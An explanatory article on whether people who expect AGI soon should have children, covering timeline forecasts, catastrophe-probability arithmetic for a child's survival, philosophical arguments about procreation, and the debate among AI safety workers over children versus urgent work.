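# Having Children When You Expect AGI Soon

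## What AGI expectations have to do with having children

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence, and some who work to make it safe, expect artificial general intelligence within years and see a sizeable chance of disaster. Since 2022, a number of them have discussed in forum threads, blog posts, podcasts and newspaper interviews what this means for whether and when to have children. Their answers range from having children as planned to waiting or not having them.

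Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but people define the threshold differently. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the criteria for the "first general AI system" include a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the system as a machine. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and scenarios, uses a stricter definition in its charts, where AGI means an AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks.

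A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Their catastrophe probability, or p(doom), is their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Neither estimate determines the other. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and thinks it will go well may be unsure what schooling or career a child will have, but not whether the child will survive. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 and thinks it will probably kill everyone would still expect a child born now to reach adulthood.

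Most of the people in the debate belong to a few overlapping circles. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the top AI companies, are asked about it in interviews. Their employees joined the debate more recently. The AI safety community consists of researchers, organisers and writers who work to prevent an AI catastrophe, many of them active on the forum LessWrong. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money. By September 2026 the fear had also reached parents outside these circles, as Shammas (2026) reported for CNN in *Parents confront a new fear*.

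### Eighteen years

A baby born in 2026 will turn 18 in 2044, so if AGI arrives in 2031, it will arrive during that child's early years. A researcher without children can treat a 2031 forecast as a matter of work, but a parent also has to consider what it means for their child's schooling.

In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, from about 1,900 forecasters, put the first general AI system in November 2030, when a child born at the time of the forecast would be four. The middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A second question, about an easier milestone that the site calls "weakly general" AI, had a median of September 2027. In June, the two medians had been February 2033 and June 2028, so the forecast for general AI moved 27 months earlier in about four months.

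The site's forecasts are also not quite consistent with each other. The median forecast is that superintelligence will follow weakly general AI by 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the date for the first general AI system. Medians do not strictly add, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, but a couple looking for one settled date would not find it on the site.

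The AI Futures Project focuses on an earlier event, the "automated coder", when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group added a method that starts from how much AI speeds up programmers today. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up is now twofold, that the automated coder requires a twentyfold speed-up, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That points to about May 2028, when a child born in 2026 would be one or two years old. If the present speed-up is only 1.2, the top of the range in one experiment the group discusses, the same calculation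 gives about May 2029.

Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, is less sure. He gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which leaves a 20% chance that the child turns eight before AI can replace the programmers. All the group's current forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a law or an agreed pause would push the dates back, which the group wants. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its proposal for governments to delay superintelligence until 2040, when the child would be 14, by slowing research, forcing more openness from the companies and spreading power among more companies and countries.

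*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model of the time. The child would be about six in 2032. The paper's criticism of the larger model matters more to a parent than that date. One input in the larger model determines whether growth in the length of task that AI can finish keeps speeding up. Changing that input alone could move the automated coder from 2028, when the child would be two, to 2049, when the child would be 23. The AI Futures Project's August update partly addresses this problem by adding the speed-up method and another that extrapolates from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the forecasters picked the inputs themselves and concede that they may have unintentionally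 leaned towards what they already believed.

Forecasts like these come from people who follow AI closely enough to make them. Many researchers outside their circles expect AGI much later, and if they are right, a child's first 18 years may pass without it.

### Four futures

Knowing when AGI will arrive is not enough for a parent to know what kind of life to expect. People in this debate have roughly four possibilities in mind, and they give them very different weights.

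AI could kill everyone, so the child may die young. Members of the AI safety community stress this risk, as do the AI lab employees who began to speak publicly in September 2026. That month, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a reprint from The New York Times. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises a Business Insider report on six AI safety experts, some of whom give higher estimates. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 50%. Zvi Mowshowitz, founder of the policy nonprofit Balsa Research, gives roughly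 70% to catastrophe or extinction within his lifetime, with much of the risk in the next two to 20 years. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives 15% over several decades and 5% within the next few years.

Each of those estimates covers its own period, but the period that matters to a parent is childhood. If Hubinger's 10% reflects the same risk every year for ten years, the risk over 18 years is 1 − 0.9^1.8, or about 17%. The same calculation raises Soares's 50% to about 71%, and both men gave their figures as minimums. Spreading the risk evenly is a crude assumption, however. If most of the danger lies in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence, and those years fall within the decade, the total for a whole childhood stays close to the ten-year figure.

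Forecasters on Metaculus are far more optimistic, giving a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Part of the gap exists because the question covers only those five years. A low forecast of extinction is also weaker evidence than a low forecast of next year's benchmark scores, because nobody would be left to credit the people who correctly predicted extinction.

Or the child may survive into a much worse world. AI safety writers call the most extreme version an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an extreme scale. Other versions are less severe. Andreas Kirsch, who has worked as a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Business Insider that a disaster comparable to the Covid-19 pandemic is quite likely within five years if governments and companies take too few precautions. He also thinks extinction is possible. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe,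 if one occurred, would reduce the human population by 95% or more. That implies a 70% chance that more people would survive, perhaps including a parent's teenage child. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe usually combine these outcomes with extinction, although a parent might judge them very differently.

People who think humanity will probably survive AGI worry that their children won't have ordinary work as adults. Gleave, whose 15% is the lowest figure in the Business Insider report, said he saves more for retirement because superintelligent AI could eliminate jobs. The median forecast on Metaculus is that 39.7% of the US population of working age or older will have jobs five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% in the mid-2020s. Only 28 people contributed to that forecast, and the middle half of its range is 17.7% to 55.6%. The site's forecasters also expect the world economy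 to be growing by about 7% a year by then, so they expect a richer world with fewer people working. Whether that is good for someone who turns 18 in 2044 depends on how the money is distributed.

The fourth possibility is a long and good life, and company leaders come closest to stressing it. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, the directors of the documentary *The AI Doc*, asked the heads of the leading AI companies whether it was still safe to have children. Most said yes in some form, as Yoonseo Lee reported in the Korean outlet DigitalToday in 2026. Their answers are not forecasts, and company leaders can sound much darker when they discuss policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. The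 leaders also have a financial interest in reassuring people, because OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to offer shares to the public within the next year, according to The Straits Times, and advice against having children would also warn investors.

Effective altruists and the safety researchers who share their outlook often worry that a child would take time away from work that might prevent the disaster, a concern separate from any of these futures.

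### Who speaks

Nearly everything known about how AI insiders think about having children comes from people who chose to speak, in forum posts, interviews or comments to reporters. These sources may miss people who had children without thinking about AI, since they have no reason to bring it up, and people who decided against children because of AI and prefer to keep that private.

Pressure at work has probably distorted the record too. Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that people had long avoided speaking too publicly about the danger because they feared seeming alarmist or extreme. He described September 2026 as "a bit of a dam break". If he is right, laboratory employees' earlier public statements made them look calmer than they were. Later statements may overstate how worried employees are in general, since the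 first to speak after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month were presumably among the most worried.

A survey could correct for some of this, but no known survey has asked AI researchers, laboratory staff, effective altruists or LessWrong readers whether AI has changed their family plans. Existing surveys of AI researchers cover only when human-level AI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is. A useful survey would have to draw its sample from a staff list or conference programme instead of relying on volunteers. It would also need a comparison group of similar age, education and income, because many professionals in expensive cities postpone children for reasons unrelated to AI. Without such a survey, nobody can say what share of AI workers has changed their family plans because of AI, or whether the number is large enough to affect a birth rate.

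The closest thing to evidence on private conduct is how the same six people in the Business Insider report approach retirement saving, though the report cautioned that they may not represent the wider field. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of extinction over the next century at 99.9% unless humanity changes course. He still saves for retirement, because even a small chance of survival makes the money matter. Mowshowitz also plans for retirement, partly for his own and his family's peace of mind. Soares has paid nothing into his retirement account since he left Google about a decade ago. Nobody could have worked out from their catastrophe probabilities alone which of the three had stopped saving, and there is little reason to expect such probabilities to predict any better who will have a child.

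## A forum question: is it wrong to create a life that may be short?

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a LessWrong user called Yoreth posted the question "Is the AI timeline too short to have children?" It is the earliest post with AI in its title on LessWrong's *Family planning* page, an index of the forum's posts on the subject that goes back to 2010. In the early years, people mostly argued about whether children make their parents happy and whether the money spent on them would do more good elsewhere.

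Yoreth had always expected to have children. For some years, Yoreth coped with predictions of AI doom by planning for futures in which they turn out wrong, since plans matter only in those futures. That stopped working as the age for starting a family approached and AGI seemed to come closer. Yoreth asked how a parent could look at a child and not already mourn its death, and whether the death would be the parent's fault if the parent had seen it coming. Yoreth also asked whether the happiness of a child without a future would be false, if the joy of childhood depends on hope for the future.

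The parent would do the mourning, while the worry about false happiness concerns the child. Guilt involves both, because a parent has reason to feel guilty only if having the child wrongs the child. Some replies switch between these worries, but an answer to one often doesn't address the others.

### Whether a short childhood is empty

Most commenters rejected the idea that a child's joy depends on the child's future. The parent of a toddler remembered enjoying books and games as a child without thinking about what came later. Another commenter thought they had enjoyed themselves more as a child than as an adult because they never had to ask whether something was a good use of time. Ulisse Mini wrote that childhoods are valuable even if the children don't reach adulthood, and guessed that children may be happier on average than adults. The angriest reply came from someone who had worked at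 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about four years, considered themselves one of the gloomiest forecasters, and was having a child that year. They found it offensive to treat a child's everyday experience as lesser than an adult's.

The replies rely on adults' memories, mostly of early childhood. The commenter who had enjoyed childhood more said that adulthood had felt unreal, "especially pre-puberty". A sixteen-year-old choosing what to study thinks about the future and may well have read the forecasts. The replies are therefore more convincing about a child who dies at six than about one who dies at sixteen.

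There is a better version of Yoreth's worry in J. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991), which argues that the value of a life is not the sum of its good moments, because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. On this view, a life that stops at ten could lack something that ten happy years don't supply. But that only makes it worse than a longer life, whereas Yoreth was choosing between whatever life a child would get and having no child.

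In a March 2023 post of advice for people worried about AI, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would much rather exist for a bit than never exist. Sherrinford (2024), in *Should you have children?*, a summary of 26 LessWrong posts on family planning, questioned this, asking whether the quality of the existence made any difference and whether a life could be so bad that Mowshowitz would turn it down. One of Mowshowitz's readers took the opposite view, saying they would love to have children but won't, because they don't want their children to die early.

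Sherrinford's objection shows that the answer depends heavily on how the catastrophe happens. A commenter in Yoreth's thread thought that in most scenarios where AI kills everyone, it does so quickly. If so, the child has some good years and then dies quickly. If the end is a famine or a long war, the final period could be bad enough to outweigh the good years, and the defence of short childhoods no longer works. That defence also doesn't cover s-risks.

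### The odds of reaching 18

The thread contains almost no numbers for the risk a child would face. A simple model assumes a constant yearly risk, h, that an AI catastrophe kills the child, and ignores every other cause of death. The child survives one year with probability 1 − h and reaches 18 with probability (1 − h)^18. The average number of birthdays the child will have, up to and including the 18th, is the sum of the chances of reaching each one.

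| Yearly risk | Chance of reaching 18 | Average birthdays, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% | 17.2 |
| 2% | 70% | 14.9 |
| 5% | 40% | 11.5 |

Hubinger's 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, and Soares's 50% is about 6.7%. If Mini is right that each year of childhood is worth having, the last column matters as well as the middle one. A risk of 5% a year cuts the child's chance of reaching adulthood by 60%, but its expected years of childhood by only 36%.

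Assuming a constant risk is a simplification, though, since most of the danger may fall in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose the total risk is 30%, and all of it falls in one year before the child turns 18. The child's chance of reaching 18 is 70% whichever year that is. But the child reaches an average of 14.1 of its first 18 birthdays if the dangerous year comes just after the fifth, and 17.1 if it comes just after the fifteenth. So the child's chance of growing up depends on the probability of catastrophe, while the timeline affects how long the child lives if a catastrophe happens.

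Uncertainty about the risk changes the figures too. Someone who thinks annual risks of 0.5% and 5% are equally likely should average the two survival chances, which gives 66%. Averaging the risks first and putting 2.75% into the formula gives 61%, which makes the danger look a little greater than it is.

Another commenter broke the fear down into a list of conditions. AGI has to arrive during the child's life, be unsafe, be unfriendly as well, make the world substantially worse for people, and kill them all. The list goes on to violent death and then torture, which the commenter saw no reason for an AI to bother with. If each of the first five conditions has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 17%. This is a good way to put a number on a vague dread, but a bad way to lower an estimate like Hubinger's, which already covers all the conditions.

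Mini also asked whether Yoreth wouldn't still have had children in the days of smallpox, when a child could have less than an even chance of growing up. The historical record roughly supports the premise. In *Infant and Child Death in the Human Environment of Evolutionary Adaptation*, Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013) collected mortality figures for many past societies. On average, about 27% of newborns died in their first year and about 46% died before adulthood, at around 15. A constant risk of 4% a year over 15 years gives the same total. The average chance of reaching 15 was therefore 54%, compared with 35% at Soares's 6.7% a year, 85% at Hubinger's 1%, and about 99% in rich countries today.

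The comparison with the past is imperfect. More than half of the historical deaths came in the first year of life, whereas a child born now might be four or twelve when the dangerous years begin. Someone who replied to Mini also pointed out that smallpox killed children separately and AI would kill them together. If each of a couple's four children had an independent 50% chance of growing up, the chance that at least one would was 94%. With a 50% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, it is 50%, however many children the couple have.

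Parents in the past also had little reliable contraception and often needed their children's labour, so having children doesn't show that they weighed the risk and accepted it. The moral part of Mini's argument still holds, because few people believe that nearly every parent before modern medicine did something wrong. Anyone who thinks a 30% chance of early death makes having a child wrong today has to explain why a 46% chance didn't make it wrong then.

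### Whether having the child wrongs it

Two of the answers to Yoreth's worry about guilt don't help much. One was that a parent doesn't know the catastrophe will happen, but people can be to blame for taking a risk with someone else's life. The other was that all children die eventually, but a death at eight is much worse than a death at eighty. Whether the parent does wrong depends on whether creating a person can harm that person, which philosophers have debated since the 1960s.

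Jan Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, thought that every duty is owed to somebody. On this view, a couple who decide against having a child who would have been happy have let nobody down, but a couple who have a child whose life is miserable have let down that child. Jeff McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named this the Asymmetry, and philosophers now usually call it the procreation asymmetry. It holds that a child's expected misery is a strong reason not to create the child, but expected happiness is no reason, or at most a weak one, to do so.

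Suppose that a couple's child will have six happy years and then die instantly. That life contains no misery to count against having the child, so on Narveson's view the couple do nothing wrong, though they also do nothing good for the child. One of the replies to Yoreth claimed that a happy child makes the world brighter, which is a reason in favour. People who accept the asymmetry reject that claim. They think the parents may have the child but can't justify the decision by how much the child will enjoy being alive.

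Risk poses a problem for the asymmetry, however. Every life includes some pain, and every child has some chance of a terrible life. If happiness counts for nothing when people decide whether to create someone, nothing outweighs that chance, and nobody should ever have children. McMahan took up this problem in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* (2009), distinguishing happiness as a reason to create a person from happiness as something that can cancel out the reasons against it. Defenders of the asymmetry need to deny only that happiness is a reason to create someone, so they can still let a likely good childhood outweigh a small chance of a dreadful end. Parents would then have to estimate how likely that end is and how bad it would be, and AI forecasts matter for both.

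David Benatar, a South African philosopher, accepts the conclusion that McMahan wants to avoid. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence always harms the person who comes into it. In his view, pain is bad and pleasure is good for someone who exists. If the person never exists, the absence of their pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, and the absence of their pleasure is not bad because nobody misses out. Never existing is therefore better than existing with respect to pain and no worse with respect to pleasure. Benatar accepts that coming into existence would be a harm even if the life were blissful except for a single pinprick.

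Benatar would tell Yoreth not to have children, but he would have said the same to a couple in 1922 or to one who expected AI to go very well. He also thinks that people who already exist usually have an interest in continuing to live, so an early death is a further harm beyond being born. For someone who agrees with him, the risk from AI strengthens a case that was already decisive. But Yoreth had wanted children without hesitation until recently, and Benatar's argument can't explain why a forecast should change that.

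Elizabeth Harman (2009), in a critical study of the book in *Noûs*, argued that Benatar switches between two meanings of "good". If he means good for the world, the absence of pain may be good even if it is good for nobody, but the absence of pleasure is then bad in the same sense. If he means good for the person, neither absence can be good or bad for someone who never exists. If he keeps to either meaning, the advantage of not existing disappears.

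Jacob Falkovich had replied to antinatalism on LessWrong in 2018, in a post that Sherrinford summarises. Falkovich said he would accept five minutes of the worst possible pain for an hour of the greatest pleasure, and denied that most lives contain more bad than good. He took antinatalists to believe that suffering is the main or only thing that matters. Benatar doesn't need that premise, because he grants that pleasure is good for anyone who exists. Falkovich also told his readers that they had every reason to expect their children's lives to be better than their own. Yoreth no longer assumed this four years later, so that part of the reply wouldn't have reassured Yoreth, though Falkovich's refusal to count pain so heavily still might have.

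Johann Frick defends the asymmetry in a different way that avoids Benatar's conclusion. In *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), he compares creating a person with making a promise. People have a reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make promises just so that they can keep them. Parents likewise have a reason to make sure that any child they have lives well, but no reason to have a child just because it would live well. For parents who expect short timelines, the comparison leaves open what they are promising. If the promise is a life worth living, the parent of a happy child who dies at eight has kept it. If it is a full life, the parent made a promise they expected to break, and Yoreth is right to feel uneasy. Most of the people who replied to Yoreth assumed that a life worth living was enough.

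Seana Shiffrin comes closest to describing the guilt itself. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she imagines a rich man who drops gold cubes from the air onto people he can't reach any other way. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man ends up far richer and may even be glad it happened, but he never agreed to the risk, and the donor owes him an apology and perhaps compensation. Shiffrin thinks having children is similar, because parents expose a child to serious harms without its consent to give it benefits it doesn't need. She doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong, but she thinks parents can be responsible for the harms their children suffer even when having them was permissible. On this account, a parent who expects AGI soon might reasonably have a child and still owe it more than other parents owe theirs, and a catastrophe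 could kill the parent before they could do anything to meet that obligation.

### Grief and regret

Even if having the child doesn't wrong the child, the parent's own pain still needs an answer. A commenter told Yoreth that their own daughter would most likely die eventually too, with or without AI, and that they weren't mourning her now because there was so much else about her to pay attention to. This is humane advice, but most parents today expect to die before their children, which is a large part of why the thought of a child's death doesn't spoil an ordinary day.

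Extinction wouldn't change that very much. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no parents to grieve, so all their suffering would come beforehand, from dread. A catastrophe that some people survived could leave parents bereaved, and in June the Metaculus forecasters thought that a catastrophe, if one came, would probably be of this kind. A parent who dreads outliving a child therefore has more reason to worry about partial disasters than about extinction.

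Historians disagree about how parents in high-mortality societies coped with the deaths of their children. Lawrence Stone, in *The Family, Sex and Marriage in England 1500–1800* (1977), thought that parents protected themselves by not becoming too attached to small children. Linda Pollock read hundreds of diaries and autobiographies for *Forgotten Children* (1983) and found parents who loved their children and grieved for them. If Pollock is right, people in the past had no special protection against the mourning that Yoreth feared. They had children anyway, and many suffered badly when those children died.

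One commenter noted that raising a child is hardest at the start, while the rewards grow with time, and suggested estimating when the rewards overtake the difficulty. The former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that this was a real argument for some people. Parents can put up with a year or three of exhaustion because it ends, so anyone who gives a lot of weight to disaster within two years shouldn't spend them pregnant or with an infant. The strength of this argument depends on the timeline. If the first two years are hard and the next 16 are rewarding, a constant risk of 5% a year leaves the parents with 9.6 rewarding birthdays on average, compared with 16 without the risk. If the catastrophe is certain to come in two years, they get none.

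The main argument on the other side was about regret. The commenter with a daughter asked how Yoreth would feel about having no children if the catastrophe never came. Another said that Yoreth should allow for being wrong, as the listeners of Harold Camping should have done when that American radio preacher predicted that the world would end in 2011. Parents who have a child before an extinction can regret it only until then, while people who gave up children for a catastrophe that didn't come may regret it for forty years.

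Let p be the chance of catastrophe, G how bad it would be for the parents to have a child who dies in it, and R how bad it would be for them to have gone without a child if no catastrophe comes. If those are the only harms, not having a child is better for them only when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × R. At a 30% chance of catastrophe, G has to be more than 2.3 times R. At 60%, it has to be more than two-thirds of R. So the regret argument is good for people with moderate fears and weak for people who agree with Soares. It also assumes that people who give up having children will regret it, and many people without children are content.

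L. A. Paul would doubt that anyone can fill in these numbers. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that people can't know beforehand what having their first child will be like for them, and that the experience may change what they care about. If she's right, Yoreth couldn't work out either R or G in advance. Reports from parents help less than they seem to for a similar reason, since people who love their children will find it hard to wish they hadn't had them, whatever the forecasts were. One LessWrong user with short timelines and two young children, for example, wrote in the thread that they had no regrets and would probably have a third.

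The parent of the toddler also advised stepping back from the forum's mood. They compared Yoreth's distress to the fears of people who decide not to have children because of climate change, and thought that people on forums were picking up panic from each other. Some may have been, but that doesn't help a parent judge whether the danger is real.

### The second child

Only one person in the thread said that AI had kept them from having a child. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later made forecasts at the AI Futures Project, wrote that he didn't have a second child because his timelines had shortened. His estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%, and by the time he wrote he expected it even sooner. A child born in 2022 would turn 18 in 2040, so by his new estimate AGI would probably arrive while a second child was growing up.

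The reason he gave was about work, though his comment can look like support for the view that it is wrong to create a short life. He thought a big part of the question was whether a person is doing something to reduce the risk from AI and whether a child would get in the way, as he thought one would in his own case. He said he saw no clear answer for people in general. The former Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee, who was at least as pessimistic as most people on the forum, was having a child that same year.

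In May 2025, Douthat (2025) asked Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* how he coped, and Kokotajlo mentioned "my wife and my kids" among the things that kept him going. The comment is therefore not a guide to his later family life. He added that he might be wrong about AI, but didn't say how he now thought about the decision he had described in 2022.

His forecasts have moved in both directions. In that interview he said he had already pushed his guess back from 2027 to about 2028. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* later reported that he expected AI to take longer to code autonomously than he had first predicted. In early 2026 he moved his date for the automated coder earlier. That July he argued in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that superintelligence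 was probably only a few years away. A couple who followed his forecasts would have had reason to reconsider at least twice in about a year, not much longer than a pregnancy.

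## Children or urgent work: the debate among AI safety and effective altruism workers

Many AI safety workers, and many effective altruists who work on other problems, have shared Kokotajlo's worry that a child would get in the way of their work.

The argument behind it is that AI may kill everyone within several years and that a fairly small number of people can make this less likely. A child born now would need the most time and energy from its parents during those same years. On this view, the parents' desire for a child and the good life that child could have matter much less than a slightly better chance of survival for eight billion people. So anyone in a position to help should work now and have children later, if humanity survives.

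If five years of one researcher's full effort lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, that work saves, on average, 8,000 of the eight billion people alive. If a child takes up a fifth of the researcher's effort, having the child means 1,600 fewer lives saved. Even if the researcher's effect is a thousand times smaller, the loss is still 1.6 lives, which is why people who accept the premises find the conclusion so hard to reject. But nobody can measure whether one researcher's effect is one in a million, zero, or slightly harmful. The same calculation also counts against holidays, hobbies and most free evenings.

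### What kind of emergency

Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) considered which parts of normal life people should put on hold because of AI. She posted it on LessWrong in July, five months before Yoreth asked about short timelines.

Salamon's answer depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it. Someone with a five-hour deadline may do well to skip sleep, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping as usual. It can make sense to sacrifice other things when people know exactly what would fix the problem. Otherwise, broad knowledge, friendships and the ability to notice new things are more likely to help. Salamon wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period came in only a couple of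 years, or in more than thirty, and she thought nobody had an accurate map of how to make AI safe. She concluded that most people should live fairly normally.

The post touches on children in one sentence. Salamon was glad to see people pursue their "romantic and reproductive goals" and "actively not excited" about people who put them aside because of AI. She called this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. When an editor suggested that she meant "worried", she said she didn't. People giving up these goals made her less hopeful about the whole movement, which she thought was using up resources it would need later.

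In the comments, she wrote that around 2016 she really wanted to try for a child, but thought she probably shouldn't because of short timelines and her ability to contribute to AI safety. She examined her gut feelings with every technique she knew, and they seemed to favour waiting until after the singularity, when superintelligence transforms the world. Most of the people she consulted thought her reasoning was sound, both then and a few years later. Looking back, she thought the decision had partly caused a kind of bleached-out depression in which she found it hard to care about anything.

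Salamon said she had found the connection very hard to see directly, and one person's account can't prove it. But her account does show that the calculation about the researcher is incomplete, because it assumes that someone who gives up a child is the same worker with more free hours. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Salamon that her story had moved him towards her view, but that he didn't feel he was giving anything up by not having children. Her warning is therefore mainly for people who badly want a child.

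A commenter called Buck defended overwork, though he said he was very unsure. He thought some people were good enough for an AI safety job only if they worked obsessively for 60 hours a week. It might be best overall for them to try, he thought, even if some burned out and left the field permanently. He didn't mention children, but few people could work those hours while caring for a baby. Salamon replied that she would agree if safety depended on one engineering project and each person's contribution mattered for only a year or two, but she thought neither was true. In 2009 she had told herself that she needed to work hard for about five years, perhaps ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort. Thirteen years later she still didn't think she was negligible. Someone who was 30 in 2009 and put off children until the emergency passed would have been 43 by then.

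Salamon's point about time also applies well to children, though she didn't apply it to them herself. A 27-year-old who waits two years can usually still have a child, while a 41-year-old often can't. Salamon was especially sceptical of people near the end of their fertile years who said they would have children after the singularity.

The argument for waiting is stronger in 2026 than when Salamon wrote, at least for people who accept the shortest forecasts. If Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date for the automated coder is right, less than two years remain, which is close to the short sprint she said she could accept. She would still want to know the sprint was in the right direction.

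### The child's side

Sherrinford, who later summarized LessWrong's family-planning posts, complained in the comments that the discussion treated children only as a way of fulfilling their parents' "reproductive goals", to be weighed against the work of saving humanity. Sherrinford asked whether expecting AGI in about eight years, and thinking it would probably go badly, should affect the decision. Sherrinford thought Salamon's advice sounded a bit like telling people to have children because their hormones made them want to, even if the world was about to end.

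The complaint is fair to the post, which doesn't mention what a child's life would be like, but a little unfair to the comments. Salamon wrote there that, to grow up, children need a part of the universe where people can live. Bensinger insisted that parents who want long and happy lives for their children already have a reason to care about AI, because he thinks the length and happiness of those lives will depend almost entirely on how the arrival of AGI goes.

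Another commenter doubted that this gives parents much reason to work on AI for their own child's sake. An expensive American university costs about $200,000 more than a state one over four years, and the commenter guessed it might be 10% better for the child. Nobody can cut the risk from AI by 10% for $200,000, or even for $20 million. Bensinger answered that trying not to be killed is hardly self-sacrifice, which is true but doesn't address the point about cost. One parent's work makes very little difference to their own child's chances, so the argument for working instead of having a child depends on the benefit to the other eight billion people. It can persuade only someone willing to give up a great deal for strangers.

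### How much work a child takes

Luisa Rodriguez and Rob Wiblin, who host a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, discussed how having children affects work in a conversation they recorded on 12 September 2025. Wiblin had a young child, and Rodriguez was six months pregnant. He guessed that having a child had cut his productivity by perhaps 20%. He thought this was partly because the early years are the most tiring, and that people with enough help or spare time might lose little or nothing.

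Wiblin also took six weeks off and then worked half time for 12 weeks, so he lost 12 weeks of work. If he then lost 20% of his work time until the child turned five, the total would be about 60 weeks out of 260, or 23%. He and his wife both worked full time, with daytime care from nannies and a nursery, so parents with less help could lose more. Mothers also lose work time to pregnancy. Rodriguez said that nausea in the first three months had kept her from working as much as usual. A woman in AI safety therefore gives up more work to have a child than a man does, and she usually has fewer years to delay having one.

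Working 23% fewer hours may not reduce a person's impact by 23%. Salamon pointed out to Buck that someone who narrowly beats the next candidate for a job contributes only the difference between their work and that candidate's, which may be small. Another commenter doubted that people who work more hours have more or better insights, and thought that AI safety needs insights most. But the most productive people in a small field may be very hard to replace, and losing 60 weeks of their work is serious.

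Wiblin accepted the argument anyway. He told Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that having a child was "probably unethical by my lights", because others lost a lot compared with what he gained. He said he was somewhat selfish and had done what he wanted. Rodriguez had spent years trying to persuade herself that a child wouldn't take much away from her work. She eventually decided that it would, but that she still needed to have one.

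Many moral philosophers would say that Wiblin was too hard on himself. Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people may give their own projects and relationships more weight than an impartial calculation would. If he is right, the researcher who has a child does nothing wrong, even if the figure of 1,600 lives is correct. But few people think this permission is unlimited. A doctor who left a hospital during an epidemic to start a family would need a stronger reason than wanting children, and some AI safety workers think they are in that doctor's position.

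Wiblin also said that, to some extent, he approved of people not organising their personal lives around large worldviews about AI, climate change or politics. He admitted this might be inconsistent and that he wasn't sure whether he endorsed it. This approach has one practical advantage, since forecasts can change several times before a child starts school.

### Whether a movement should frown on children

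Effective altruists had a similar argument in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum. One member had written that the best reason to have children is that it would make the parents happier or more productive, and that anyone who claimed raising a child was the most useful thing they could do bore the burden of proof. Another member answered that this might be sensible for each person but still bad for the movement, because many talented people would stay away if effective altruists became known as people who thought themselves too important to have children.

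That reply is the strongest in the exchange because it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If a field of a few thousand people loses a few good recruits because it seems hostile to families, the loss could exceed what it gains from its members working longer hours. Nobody in the exchange had figures on how many people had stayed away, though one commenter, a parent, agreed that movements that look down on having children repel the best people.

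The author's other reasons were weaker. One was that the world's population may start to shrink this century and end economic growth, though the author conceded that this depends on AI timelines. Three years later, Wiblin told Rodriguez that he doesn't worry about falling birth rates at all, because he expects AI to replace human workers within decades. Another reason was that the children might grow up to do important work. A child born in 2022 would leave university in about 2044, and a commenter mentioned that some people discount future work by more than 10% a year. At 10%, an hour of work 22 years from now is worth about seven minutes today, and it may be worth nothing if AGI arrives first. Another commenter warned that having children in the hope that they will change the world could harm them or their relationship with their parents.

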